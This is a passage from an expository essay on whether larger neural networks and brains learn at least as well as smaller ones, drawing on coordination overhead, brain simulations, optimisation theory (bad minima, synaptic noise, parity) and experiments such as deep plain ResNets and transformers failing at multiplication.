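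Both formulas assume that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, which Gunther also discusses, lets the job grow with the number of processors, which gives a speed-up of $s + (1-s)N$. With $s = 0.05$, 100 processors do about 95 times as much work per hour as one. Gustafson's law fits the commenter's example of a large brain working on two problems at once better than Amdahl's law does, but the original proof is about solving the *same* problems in the same time.

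The analogy shows that adding parts can slow a system down, but it doesn't give a value of $k$ for brains. The slowdown Gunther describes occurs when every processor has to exchange data with every other, for example to keep their copies of a shared database consistent. He classifies parallel text search as free of this slowdown. If each neuron has a fixed number of connections, doubling the number of neurons only doubles the number of connections, and each signal has its own synapse instead of waiting for a shared cable. The penalty for size could therefore be much smaller in brains than in the example, or take a different form.

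### Leaving the spare processors idle

A computer with 100 processors can use only 31 of them and get the peak speed-up of 9.0. The speed-up drops to 6.3 only if all 100 have to take part. If the computer can always choose how many processors to use, adding more never lowers its best speed.

Computers can do this because they have software that decides which processors get work, and people can measure how many processors work best for a given job. A brain would need its own way to keep spare neurons from interfering. This is easy to build in a ReLU network. If a control unit outputs 1 and has a connection of strength −100 to each spare unit, the spare units output zero as long as their other inputs and offset add up to no more than 100. When the control unit outputs zero, the spare units can do other work. Brains have inhibitory neurons that can suppress other neurons in a similar way.

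The larger brain would also have to switch off the right neurons for each problem quickly enough. The neurons left active would still need the small brain's connections, or others that work as well, and switching off two thirds of the neurons would not fix bad connections among the rest. The reply therefore addresses the point about processor cores but not the one about connections.

### A network programmed to run another

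Someone who is free to choose the connections can make one network simulate another without any slowdown. Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, did this with recurrent networks, whose connections form loops so that their activity keeps changing without new input. The neurons in their networks follow

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + g(Ar + Bx + d),$$

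where $r$ lists the activities of the neurons, $x$ the inputs and $d$ the offsets. $A$ contains the strengths of the connections between neurons, $B$ those of the connections from the inputs, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the neurons react. The function $g$ is an S-shaped rule that limits each neuron's response.

Kim and Bassett kept $A$, $B$ and $d$ fixed and calculated only the output strengths, $W$. They first approximated each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the inputs, their rates of change and their products. Each neuron has different random strengths, so each gives a different sum. They then solved for the values of $W$ that combine these sums into a chosen formula. When they fed the outputs back in as inputs, the network followed the formula by itself. They needed no training examples because they calculated $W$ from the equations.

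They used the method to program a guest network of 12 neurons with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables. They then programmed the guest's own equations into a host network of 1,000 neurons. Combining the host's activities with its output strengths gives the activities of the guest's 12 neurons. Applying the guest's output strengths to those activities gives the three Lorenz variables.

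Each simulated neuron is a pattern spread over the host's 1,000 neurons, so the host simulates the guest without containing it. The host runs at the guest's pace but is much larger, with about 83 neurons for each of the guest's and 12,000 output strengths where the guest needs 36. A smaller host might also work, but the example gives no reason to think that one twice the guest's size would be enough. Kim and Bassett also built logic gates from 30 neurons each, including one that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The toy network does this with three units, but Kim and Bassett's gates also have to settle into the right answer and hold it over time.

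The main limitation is that the approximation works only near the activity levels for which Kim and Bassett calculated it. Within that range, their work demonstrates the possibility claim for simulation well. It provides no evidence about the learning claim, because people who already knew the guest's equations set the host's connection strengths.

### The cost of imitating neurons

The units in Kim and Bassett's networks are much simpler than living neurons. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) tested how deep a network must be to imitate a more realistic neuron. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex, from its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model to the millisecond. When the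 researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

These networks reproduced the electrical output of one simulated cell with fixed synapses, not a living cell whose synapses change as an animal learns. Training succeeded only with this many layers, but a shallower network with better connection strengths might exist. Even so, the result gives reason not to treat one artificial unit as equal to one neuron, since an artificial network with more units than a brain has neurons may still be too small to imitate it.

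How much of this detail a simulation needs depends on what it has to reproduce. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) left out nearly all of it in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing*. They used the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds its inputs to a total that decays over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They set the strength of each connection using the number of synapses between the two neurons and a prediction of whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others.

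When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the activity spread to neurons that respond to taste and help start feeding in real flies. Experiments on live flies confirmed the model's predictions about which neurons trigger the feeding movement. The researchers also used the model to identify a circuit for cleaning the antennae. The model left out the shapes of neurons, their background activity and chemical signals that spread beyond synapses, and it did not learn. It therefore reproduced the responses of some circuits but not the behaviour of a whole fly. Its success with such simple units is evidence that much depends on the connections.

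### The largest simulations

Researchers have simulated networks far larger than a fly's brain, but with much less information about individual connections. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo announced that Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues had simulated a whole mouse cortex. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, in 86 connected regions according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in them, as the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains. The simulation reproduced the cortex at rest, not while solving a problem, and did not include other parts of the brain.

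This level of detail takes a lot of computing power. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mouse simulation used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is one node for about every 62 neurons.

Simpler neurons take less computation to simulate, but communication can still slow a simulation down. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated patches of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex on 32 graphics processors. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and one second of activity took about 15 seconds to simulate. They say the exchange of signals between computers is the main bottleneck in such simulations. Their model reproduced the firing statistics of an earlier version, in a state that resembles rest in lightly anaesthetised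 monkeys. It represented each area by a single square millimetre of cortex and did not perform a visual task.

Golosio and colleagues also projected that their method could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Feng and colleagues have since run a larger network, CerebroSim, on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, in line with common estimates for a whole human brain.

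Most of the engineering in CerebroSim deals with messages and memory. Each process sends signals to about 19,000 others on average. The messages average only 357 bytes, while the cables work best with several thousand bytes at a time, so CerebroSim routes messages through intermediate nodes that bundle those going the same way. Because signals take time to travel between neurons in a real brain, it can also send some messages before the simulated neurons are due to receive them. To save memory, it recalculates synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, only about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum.

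Yet CerebroSim lost little speed as it grew. Its efficiency was 91% when the network grew with the number of nodes, and 94% when more nodes shared a network of fixed size. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a less efficient system, which ran a randomly connected network of up to 860 million neurons on 30 computers. It reports efficiencies of 36% and 53% relative to runs on three computers, based on single runs on shared machines. Coordination overhead evidently depends on how a system organises its communication as well as on its size, so the objection about processor cores identifies a real risk, but good design can reduce it.

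CerebroSim has as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, but its wiring comes from brain scans that show pathways between regions and cannot show individual synapses. It therefore simulates a network with roughly human proportions, not any person's brain. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, who said of the plans for JUPITER that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain but cannot make simulations of the brain.

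## What theory says about network size and learning

In most of the simulations above, people set the connection strengths. A growing brain, or a network that starts with random strengths, has to find good ones by learning. Theory shows that extra units can make good strengths easier to find, and it also identifies the limits of this advantage. For networks that learn, this is a better argument for size than the fact that a larger network can contain a smaller one.

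### How extra units open a way down

Gradient descent is like walking downhill on a surface where height is the error and each connection strength is a direction. It stalls at a critical point, where the slope is zero. A critical point is a minimum if the error rises in every direction from it, and a bad minimum if other connection strengths would give a lower error. If the error falls in some directions, the point is a saddle, which training can eventually leave.

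Zhang and colleagues used their unit-splitting construction to prove that every critical point of a narrow network reappears in every wider network of the same depth, a result called the embedding principle. Suppose we split a unit at a critical point into two copies with shares $a$ and $1-a$ of its outgoing strength. The network's output stays the same, so the slope of the error with respect to each copy's outgoing strength is still zero, as it was for the original unit. The slopes with respect to the copies' incoming strengths are $a$ and $1-a$ times the original slope, so they are zero too.

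The wider network therefore inherits every point at which the narrow one stalls. But the two copies can now move apart, which may reduce the error. Take a unit with one input $x$, incoming strength $w$, outgoing strength $v$ and a smooth rule $\sigma$. Change the copies' incoming strengths to $w + (1-a)\varepsilon$ and $w - a\varepsilon$. The main effects of the two changes cancel, and the error changes by roughly

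$$\tfrac12\,a(1-a)\,K\varepsilon^2, \qquad K = v\sum_x r(x)\,\sigma''(wx)\,x^2,$$

where $r(x)$ is the output minus the right answer and $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the unit's rule bends. If $K$ is negative, an equal split ($a = \tfrac12$) opens a way down, and a minimum of the narrow network becomes a saddle of the wider one. If $K$ is positive, an equal split does not help in this direction. A split with $a = 2$ does, because $a(1-a)$ is then −2.

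Zhang and colleagues tested equal splits on a network with two hidden units that had stalled at a minimum while fitting a curve. As the width grew from two to three to four, the number of independent directions in which the error fell rose from 0 to 1 to 2. On a standard set of flower measurements, the stalled network was already at a saddle, and the number rose from 3 to 5 to 7. They did not measure how quickly training follows these directions.

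Large networks seem to pass through the critical points of small ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on 50 data points. Training stalled when the network's output was close to the best a single unit can produce, then resumed and ended near the best output of a three-unit network. They also trained 400 ReLU units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. At one stall, the units had formed 58 groups, each with nearly parallel incoming strengths, apart from some units too weak to matter. They replaced each group with one unit and trained the smaller network until it stalled at the same error. The two networks then agreed on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. Both large networks started with small random strengths, and networks that start differently may not form such groups.

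### Bad minima

A network can be exactly large enough for a task and still be hard to train. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) used a fixed "teacher" network to produce the right answers and trained a "student" network to match them. The teacher added up the outputs of $k$ ReLU units whose weight vectors were at right angles to each other, so a student with $k$ units could match it perfectly. For each combination of sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points and used exact arithmetic to check that the points where it got stuck were close to genuine minima.

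| Units in the teacher | Runs trapped, student of equal size | Runs trapped, one extra unit | Runs trapped, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 18 units in the teacher, adding two units to the student cut the failure rate from 90% to zero. This is good evidence for Alexander's friend's explanation that a system with more than enough components finds a working combination sooner. The students started from random strengths, not from a copy of a working smaller network. Safran and Shamir only tried students of up to 20 units, and they note that larger networks may still have bad minima with two extra units. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020), by Safran, Gilad Yehudai and Shamir, later proved that even a tiny excess of units helps eliminate bad minima in this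 setting.

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir describe two extremes of network size in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014). A single unit can have exponentially many bad minima, while a network whose last hidden layer has as many units as there are training examples is generally easy to fit. With $m$ examples and $m$ units, the trainer can leave the random incoming strengths alone and solve $m$ linear equations for the $m$ outgoing strengths. However, Livni and colleagues warn that such a network will overfit, fitting the training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones.

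Extra width does not always remove bad minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which students of every width from three upwards have a bad minimum. They found one for a three-unit student, then split one of its units into copies with positive shares of its outgoing strength. As in the case of positive $K$, the copies have equal incoming strengths, so no small change in the strengths reduces the error and the wider student also has a bad minimum.

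Adding a skip connection, which sends a weighted sum of the inputs straight to the output with weights learned in training, does help. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, with this connection, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad minima in which its outgoing strengths are non-negative. The theorem requires the teacher's outgoing strengths to be positive and its lists of incoming strengths to lie in one plane. It doesn't cover how often gradient descent ends in the minima that the skip connection removes, so they may be rare in practice.

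### Noisy connections and the best size

The results so far assume that a connection keeps its strength until training changes it. But synapses also fluctuate by themselves, and Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary (2019) argue in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* that these fluctuations give a circuit an optimal size for learning a task. Raman and O'Leary (2018) describe the simulations and the mathematics in a preprint with the same title.

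They also trained student networks to reproduce the output of a teacher network with random, fixed connection strengths. The smallest student had the same layout as the teacher, so it could learn the task perfectly. They made larger students by adding hidden units in a way that left the output unchanged. All students therefore began with the same behaviour and error, and differed only in how many units and connections they had beyond what the task needed. Each student then learned by gradient descent with errors added to its learning signal.

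When the connections themselves were free of noise, larger student networks learned faster and ended with lower error. If each connection also fluctuated slightly, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse. A student network beyond that size could represent everything the smaller one could, and started with its exact behaviour, but still ended with more error.

To see why, suppose that feedback about the error arrives at intervals of length $T$ and that the circuit has $N$ synapses. Between two rounds of feedback, the strengths move for three reasons:

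- Learning moves them downhill at a total rate $g_1$.
- Processes that have nothing to do with the task, such as mistakes in the feedback or the learning of something else, move them at a total rate $g_2$.
- Each synapse drifts randomly and independently, with a variance of $g_3^2T$ over the interval.

The drift of one synapse does not cancel that of another when we measure the length of the whole step, because squared lengths add up. The squared drift of all $N$ synapses is therefore $g_3^2NT$ on average. Dividing it by $T^2$ gives the squared rate. If the three kinds of movement are independent, the average squared rate of change is

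$$g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \frac{g_3^2N}{T},$$

and multiplying this by $T^2$ gives the squared size of the step. Going from 100 synapses to 10,000 multiplies the last term by 100 but leaves the useful movement $g_1$ the same.

A long step is harmful because the slope changes along the way. Movement in a random direction raises the error, on average, in proportion to its squared length and to the average curvature of the error surface. Extra synapses make the step longer, but they can also spread the curvature over more directions, so that the surface becomes flatter on average. If the average curvature falls as $1/\sqrt N$, the harm from the two unhelpful kinds of movement is proportional to

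$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(g_2^2 + \frac{g_3^2N}{T}\right).$$

This expression is smallest when the two terms in brackets are equal, at $N = Tg_2^2/g_3^2$. With $T = 1$, $g_2 = 1.5$ and $g_3 = 0.05$, the best size is 900 synapses, where the expression is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for 100 synapses and 0.27 for 10,000. Without synaptic noise, $g_3$ is zero and the harm keeps falling as the circuit grows.

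Whether an optimal network size exists depends on how the curvature changes with size. In a single linear layer whose inputs and outputs grow in proportion, with the total strength of the input held fixed, the curvature falls as $1/\sqrt N$. If it fell as $1/N$, the harm would be proportional to $g_2^2/N + g_3^2/T$, which never rises as $N$ grows. The preprint in effect assumes that the curvature, relative to the slope, falls as $1/N$. Its formula still has an optimum because it multiplies by the squared rate twice, once within its measure of curvature and once outside it. The printed derivation therefore does not establish an optimum for circuits in general.

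The simulations are better evidence because they did not use the formula. Raman and O'Leary trained networks with 5 to 120 hidden units at three levels of synaptic noise, repeating each run 12 times, and report that the best sizes matched their predictions. For the settings they used, their formula gives nearly the same optimum as the simpler calculation here. The optimum falls from about 2,500 synapses to 900 as $g_3$ rises from 0.03 to 0.05.

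The result also depends on three other assumptions. The first is that the total useful movement $g_1$ does not grow with the circuit, so each synapse learns more slowly in a larger one. The second is that the noise per synapse does not depend on the number of synapses. If $g_3^2$ fell in proportion to $1/N$, the noise term would stop growing. Raman and O'Leary speculate that large circuits could evolve only once synapses had become more reliable. The third is that the whole circuit works on one task of fixed difficulty. A larger brain could instead have more circuits, each close to its own best size, if it could keep them from interfering with one another.

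Later work is relevant to some of these assumptions but does not test the optimum itself. Raman and O'Leary, in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, note that most of the change in synaptic connections continues when an animal is not learning, which supports the idea that synapses fluctuate substantially on their own. By contrast, in the simulated circuits of *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, performance and robustness improved with the number of neurons, and in the model in *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage*, synaptic noise during learning helps a circuit store memories reliably. These models use different tasks and learning rules, so they do not refute the optimum, but they make it harder to generalise from one model to brains.

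The University of Cambridge's *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?* suggests that the result may help explain learning disorders associated with too many connections, including some forms of autism. The simulations did not test this hypothesis. The preprint proposes testing the theory more directly by estimating synaptic noise in different nervous systems and checking whether their size follows the theory.

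### Why gradient descent cannot see parity

Bad minima and noise make learning harder even when the slope points towards a solution. In the parity problem, where a network must learn whether an unknown selection of its inputs contains an odd number of 1s, the slope contains almost no information about the solution. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with $10d$ hidden ReLU units on parities of $d$ inputs. At around 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training, even though $3d/2$ units are enough to represent any of these parities.

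For parity, a nearly correct selection of inputs does no better than guessing. Suppose the selection contains ten inputs and a network has identified nine of them. The missing input is 1 half the time, so the parity of the nine matches the right answer in exactly half of all cases. The parities of any two different selections also agree in exactly half of all cases.

This makes it possible to calculate how much the slope depends on the target. Write the right answer $y$ as 1 or −1, and let $p$ be the network's output. With half the squared gap as the error, the slope with respect to a strength $w_j$ is the average over all inputs of

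$$(p - y)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_j} = p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_j} - y\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_j}.$$

Only the last term involves the right answer, so gradient descent learns about the target from the correlation between $y$ and the output's sensitivity to each strength. Let $G^2$ be the average squared sensitivity, summed over all strengths. The parities of the $2^d$ possible selections are uncorrelated, so a sensitivity that correlates strongly with one parity can correlate only weakly with the others. The squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities therefore add up to at most $G^2$, and for a randomly chosen target, the squared signal is at most $G^2/2^d$ on average.

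With 30 inputs, $2^d$ is about a billion, so the signal is typically no more than about 1/33,000 of $G$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this bound for any architecture. A larger network may have a larger $G$, but $G^2$ would have to double with every added input to keep the bound from shrinking.

Their argument concerns a target chosen at random. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for every fixed parity, including the parity of all inputs. If the network starts with ordinary random connection strengths and small random disturbances affect gradient descent, the number of steps needed for any meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of inputs included in the parity.

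The examples contain plenty of information. Let $s_i$ be 1 if input $i$ belongs to the selection and 0 otherwise. If only inputs 1 and 3 are on in an example and the answer is "odd", then $s_1 + s_3$ is odd. Thirty independent examples give thirty such equations, which a computer can solve almost instantly. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that this method works only if the answers contain no errors. With random errors, the best known method takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs.

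Some forms of gradient descent also escape the bound, which concerns the average slope over all inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent on very small batches of examples can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting strengths, which do not depend on the target parity. Parity is therefore hard for ordinary training from ordinary random strengths, even in a larger network.

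### What intermediate steps change

Parity becomes much easier to learn if training also supplies some of the intermediate steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) breaks the parity of $k$ inputs into a tree of two-input parities. With eight relevant inputs, the network first finds the parity of each of four pairs, then combines the four results into two, and those two into one. Each of these seven parities is the toy task of detecting exactly one 1. Training on the correct answer to every step gives the network a usable signal for each small task.

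Revealing even one step of the answer during training can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning a parity of $k$ among $d$ inputs takes on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples. If training reveals part of the answer to a three-input parity, the remaining task is a two-input parity, which takes about $d$ examples instead of about $d^2$. With 100 inputs, the number falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

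Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pictures. Each example consisted of $k$ images of a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to give the parity of the slopes. They trained one network only on the final answer and a second also on the slope of each line. The second learned far faster, and as $k$ grew, the first made no progress, even though it got 20,000 training steps and the second got only 2,500. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from what they were trained on.

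More recent theorems extend this to transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers parities in which the number of relevant inputs $k$ grows in proportion to the total number $n$. A transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns them if training supplies the intermediate results in $\log_2 k$ stages, with slightly more than $n^2$ examples per stage. Without those results, iterative training with polynomially many examples and queries does no better than chance. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better bound for learning the parity of all inputs with intermediate steps than without them.

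The network may be able to learn some of these intermediate steps on its own. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model on the parity of the first few inputs and then adds one input at a time. In each phase the model produces an internal token, a list of numbers that it can use in the next phase. If the token already holds the parity of the first five inputs, the model only has to combine it with the sixth. In experiments, this worked substantially better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the tokens. The trainer no longer has to supply the intermediate results but still has to choose a helpful order of tasks.

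Dividing training into stages is not enough without such help. In *Multigrade Neural Network Approximation* (Zhang, Shen and Xu, 2026), each stage freezes the existing layers and trains a new block to correct the remaining error. The paper proves that suitable blocks exist for any continuous function on a bounded region, with the error shrinking towards zero as more blocks are added. It does not prove that gradient descent finds them. For an unknown parity, gradient descent would lack a useful signal for training the first block, just as it would for a complete network.

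### Which connections can change

Training usually adjusts every connection strength in an artificial network, but an animal may change only a small fraction of its synapses when it learns a task. In *The impact of allocation strategies in subset learning on the expressive power of neural networks*, Schlisselberg and Darshan (2025) asked whether it matters which connections can change. They used a teacher network and a student network with the same architecture. The student could adjust only some of its strengths, while the others kept random values. They calculated the probability that some setting of the adjustable strengths would reproduce the teacher's outputs on a given number of examples.

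A single linear layer shows how much the placement of adjustable strengths can matter. Suppose the layer has two outputs and must match the teacher on three examples, which gives three equations per output. With six adjustable strengths, three leading to each output, both sets of equations have a solution. If one strength is moved from the second output to the first, the second output has three equations but only two unknowns, and the probability of a match drops from 1 to 0.

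Schlisselberg and Darshan found similar jumps in linear networks with several layers and in those with loops. The student could not match the teacher when too many adjustable connections were placed on a few units, and spreading them more widely generally helped. Simulations of ReLU networks with one hidden layer showed the same tendency. On images of handwritten digits, a student with 1,000 hidden units always matched the teacher once the adjustable connections were spread over more than 40 of those units.

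In their simulations of networks with loops, larger networks were also more likely to produce a match when the adjustable connections covered the same proportion of units. A larger brain may therefore tolerate a poor choice of changeable synapses better than a smaller one, but having more changeable synapses does not guarantee that it can learn what the smaller brain learns. The calculations also do not show whether a learning procedure would find suitable connection strengths.

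## Experiments in which larger networks do worse than smaller ones

Theory shows that gradient descent can miss good connection strengths, and experiments show when it does. The simplest test is to train a smaller and a larger network on the same examples. If the larger one makes more mistakes, it must get some examples wrong that the smaller one gets right, so the actuality claim is false for that pair. The cause may be what the larger network can represent, the training procedure, the data or the objective (the score that training tries to improve).

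### Deeper networks with higher training error

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a deeper network could copy a shallower one and use its extra layers to pass the result on unchanged, so its training error should be no higher. They tested this with "plain" networks, in which each layer receives signals only from the layer before it. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. A network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, both on the 50,000 training pictures and on new ones. With 110 layers, the error rose above 60%.

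The problem also appeared on ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, out of 50,000 validation images not used in training.

| Design | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcut connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The plain networks differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but the 18-layer network must have correctly classified at least 300 images that the 34-layer one got wrong.

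Throughout training, the 34-layer plain network had higher error than the shallower network even on the training images. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training examples.

Vanishing gradients were another possible cause. To find the slope for an early layer, training multiplies one factor for each later layer. If 34 factors were each one half, their product would be about 6 parts in 100 billion, and the early layers would hardly learn. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that this happened. Their networks rescaled the signals in every layer to keep them from dying out, and the researchers checked that the slopes stayed a reasonable size. The 34-layer network also reached a respectable accuracy, so training was working to some extent. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem. The researchers suspected that deep plain networks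 learn extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

Their remedy was the shortcut connection, which carries a block's input $x$ past two layers and adds it to their result $F(x)$:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

Suppose the best thing a block can do is pass its input on unchanged. To do this, a plain layer of 64 fully connected units needs 64 connection strengths of exactly 1 and 4,032 of exactly 0. With the shortcut, as in a transformer, $F(x)$ only has to be zero, which training can approach by shrinking all the strengths, so copying becomes easy to learn. In the comparison above, the shortcuts added no adjustable connections, yet the 34-layer network went from slightly worse than the 18-layer one to clearly better. Kaiming He and colleagues also found that blocks with shortcuts generally made small changes to their input, as one would expect if good solutions are close to copying.

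The 34-layer plain network could represent anything the 18-layer one could, and both had the same data and objective. The problem was the combination of gradient descent with the plain design.

A larger network can do worse even with shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, a network with shortcuts and 1,202 layers misclassified 7.93% of new pictures, compared with 6.43% for the best of five networks with 110 layers. He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because both had similar, very low training error. On that explanation, 50,000 training pictures were too few for the larger network's 19.4 million parameters.

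### Writing an algorithm into the connections

He et al. argued that a good setting of the deeper network existed, but they did not build one. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) built good settings for a different kind of task. They used neural compilation, which translates an algorithm into connection strengths without any training, and compared the results with the settings that training finds.

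The tasks involve graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Breadth-first search explores all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting point to all others. The networks keep a list of numbers for each point and repeatedly update it using the neighbouring points' lists.

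For Bellman-Ford, four numbers per point are enough: the shortest distance found so far, whether the search has reached the point, the previous point on the route, and the point's label. Saldyt and Kambhampati set the strengths so that, for each point, the network picks the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance. If one neighbour is 3 from the start and 2 from the point, and another is 1 from the start and 5 from the point, the totals are 5 and 6, so the network picks the first. A network with only 500 parameters can run the whole algorithm this way without error.

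Training did not find this solution. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of the same small size from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, these networks scored 39% on average and 59% at best. The compiled network had additional connections that made the algorithm easier to write down. With the same connections, the trained networks scored 74% on average and 89% at best, compared with 100% for the compiled network.

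Far larger networks, with about 5 million parameters and the same additional connections, averaged 97.8% on test graphs of the same size as the training graphs, and the best reached 99.4%. Size helped a great deal, but a trained network 10,000 times as large as the compiled one still made mistakes that the compiled one did not. Since the compiled network shows that a network can represent the solution, the remaining explanation is the training procedure.

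The depth-first search result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Networks trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones averaged 95% on breadth-first search but only 12% on depth-first search. At the sizes they had trained on, they scored about 99% on depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspected that the intermediate steps shown in training were longer and more complicated for depth-first search, so they lengthened the steps for one algorithm and simplified them for the other, but the scores hardly changed. They propose that gradient descent is better at learning algorithms that do many things in parallel than algorithms that must proceed one step at a time. However, they compiled the other two algorithms but not depth-first search, so their experiments do not rule out a fault in representation for it.

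They also continued to train the compiled networks. The networks often drifted away from the perfect solution, depending on the order of the examples, and average scores fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other.

### Why transformers fail to learn multiplication

Long multiplication is another task that a small network can represent but does not learn through ordinary training. In 12 × 34, the units digit comes from one product, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from two, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

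In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one quickly, and the third from the right later. It never learned the four digits in between, even though they were the only remaining source of error. A 12-layer transformer failed in the same way and also got about 1% of complete answers right.

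Bai and colleagues found two changes to training that each enabled the two-layer network to learn the task. In the first, the training examples initially included all the written steps of the calculation, and the researchers removed a few more symbols from the beginning of the steps in each round. By the end, the examples contained only the two numbers and the answer, and the network got every test problem right. In the second, they didn't change the examples but added a term to the objective that also trained the network to predict the running sum for each digit of the answer, meaning the relevant products plus the carry. Accuracy rose to 99%.

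Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of the network trained on the written steps computes and stores products of pairs of digits, and the second layer retrieves the ones needed for the next digit. Gradient descent had left the untreated network stuck at a point where it used too few of the digits. As with parity, the final answers alone gave training too little guidance towards the intermediate results, and making the network six times as deep did not correct this. Larger increases may do more, since they cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%. Their second repair also required somebody who already knew how multiplication works.

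Writing out steps helps a model only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) tested very small transformers that wrote out their work and still got no multi-digit multiplication completely right. For 983 × 43, one model found all six partial products, which add up to 42,269, but gave the sum as 43,992. The fault was in the format of the training data, which required the model to add as many as nine numbers in a single step.

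Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that multiplication is hard only because researchers present the digits in a row. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for a single step from numbers of two to six binary digits. By repeating this step, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error in the tests. A transformer with 6,625 parameters also learned the single step perfectly, but failed when it repeated the step on larger grids. Its attention mechanism takes in the whole grid at once, so what it learned on small grids did not carry over to larger ones.

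A network about 20 times as large did much worse, but the two also differed in design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smaller network started with all the products already in its grid and was trained on the correct result of every step, which is much more help than Bai and colleagues' first network received. The experiment does show that a small network whose design suits the task can beat a larger one whose design does not.

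The advantage of a larger network can also depend on the order of training. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes transformers trained on several rules for continuing number sequences. When there were two rules and some of the numbers were hidden, training on both rules at once failed, but adding one after the other worked. With rules added one at a time, a two-layer transformer learned up to five rules and a four-layer one up to ten. The deeper network also needed fewer passes through the examples.

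### How few linear pieces networks use

The earlier network with 20 ReLU units in ten layers had 1,024 straight pieces only because its connection strengths fit together exactly. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) asked how many pieces a network has when its connection strengths are random and after it is trained.

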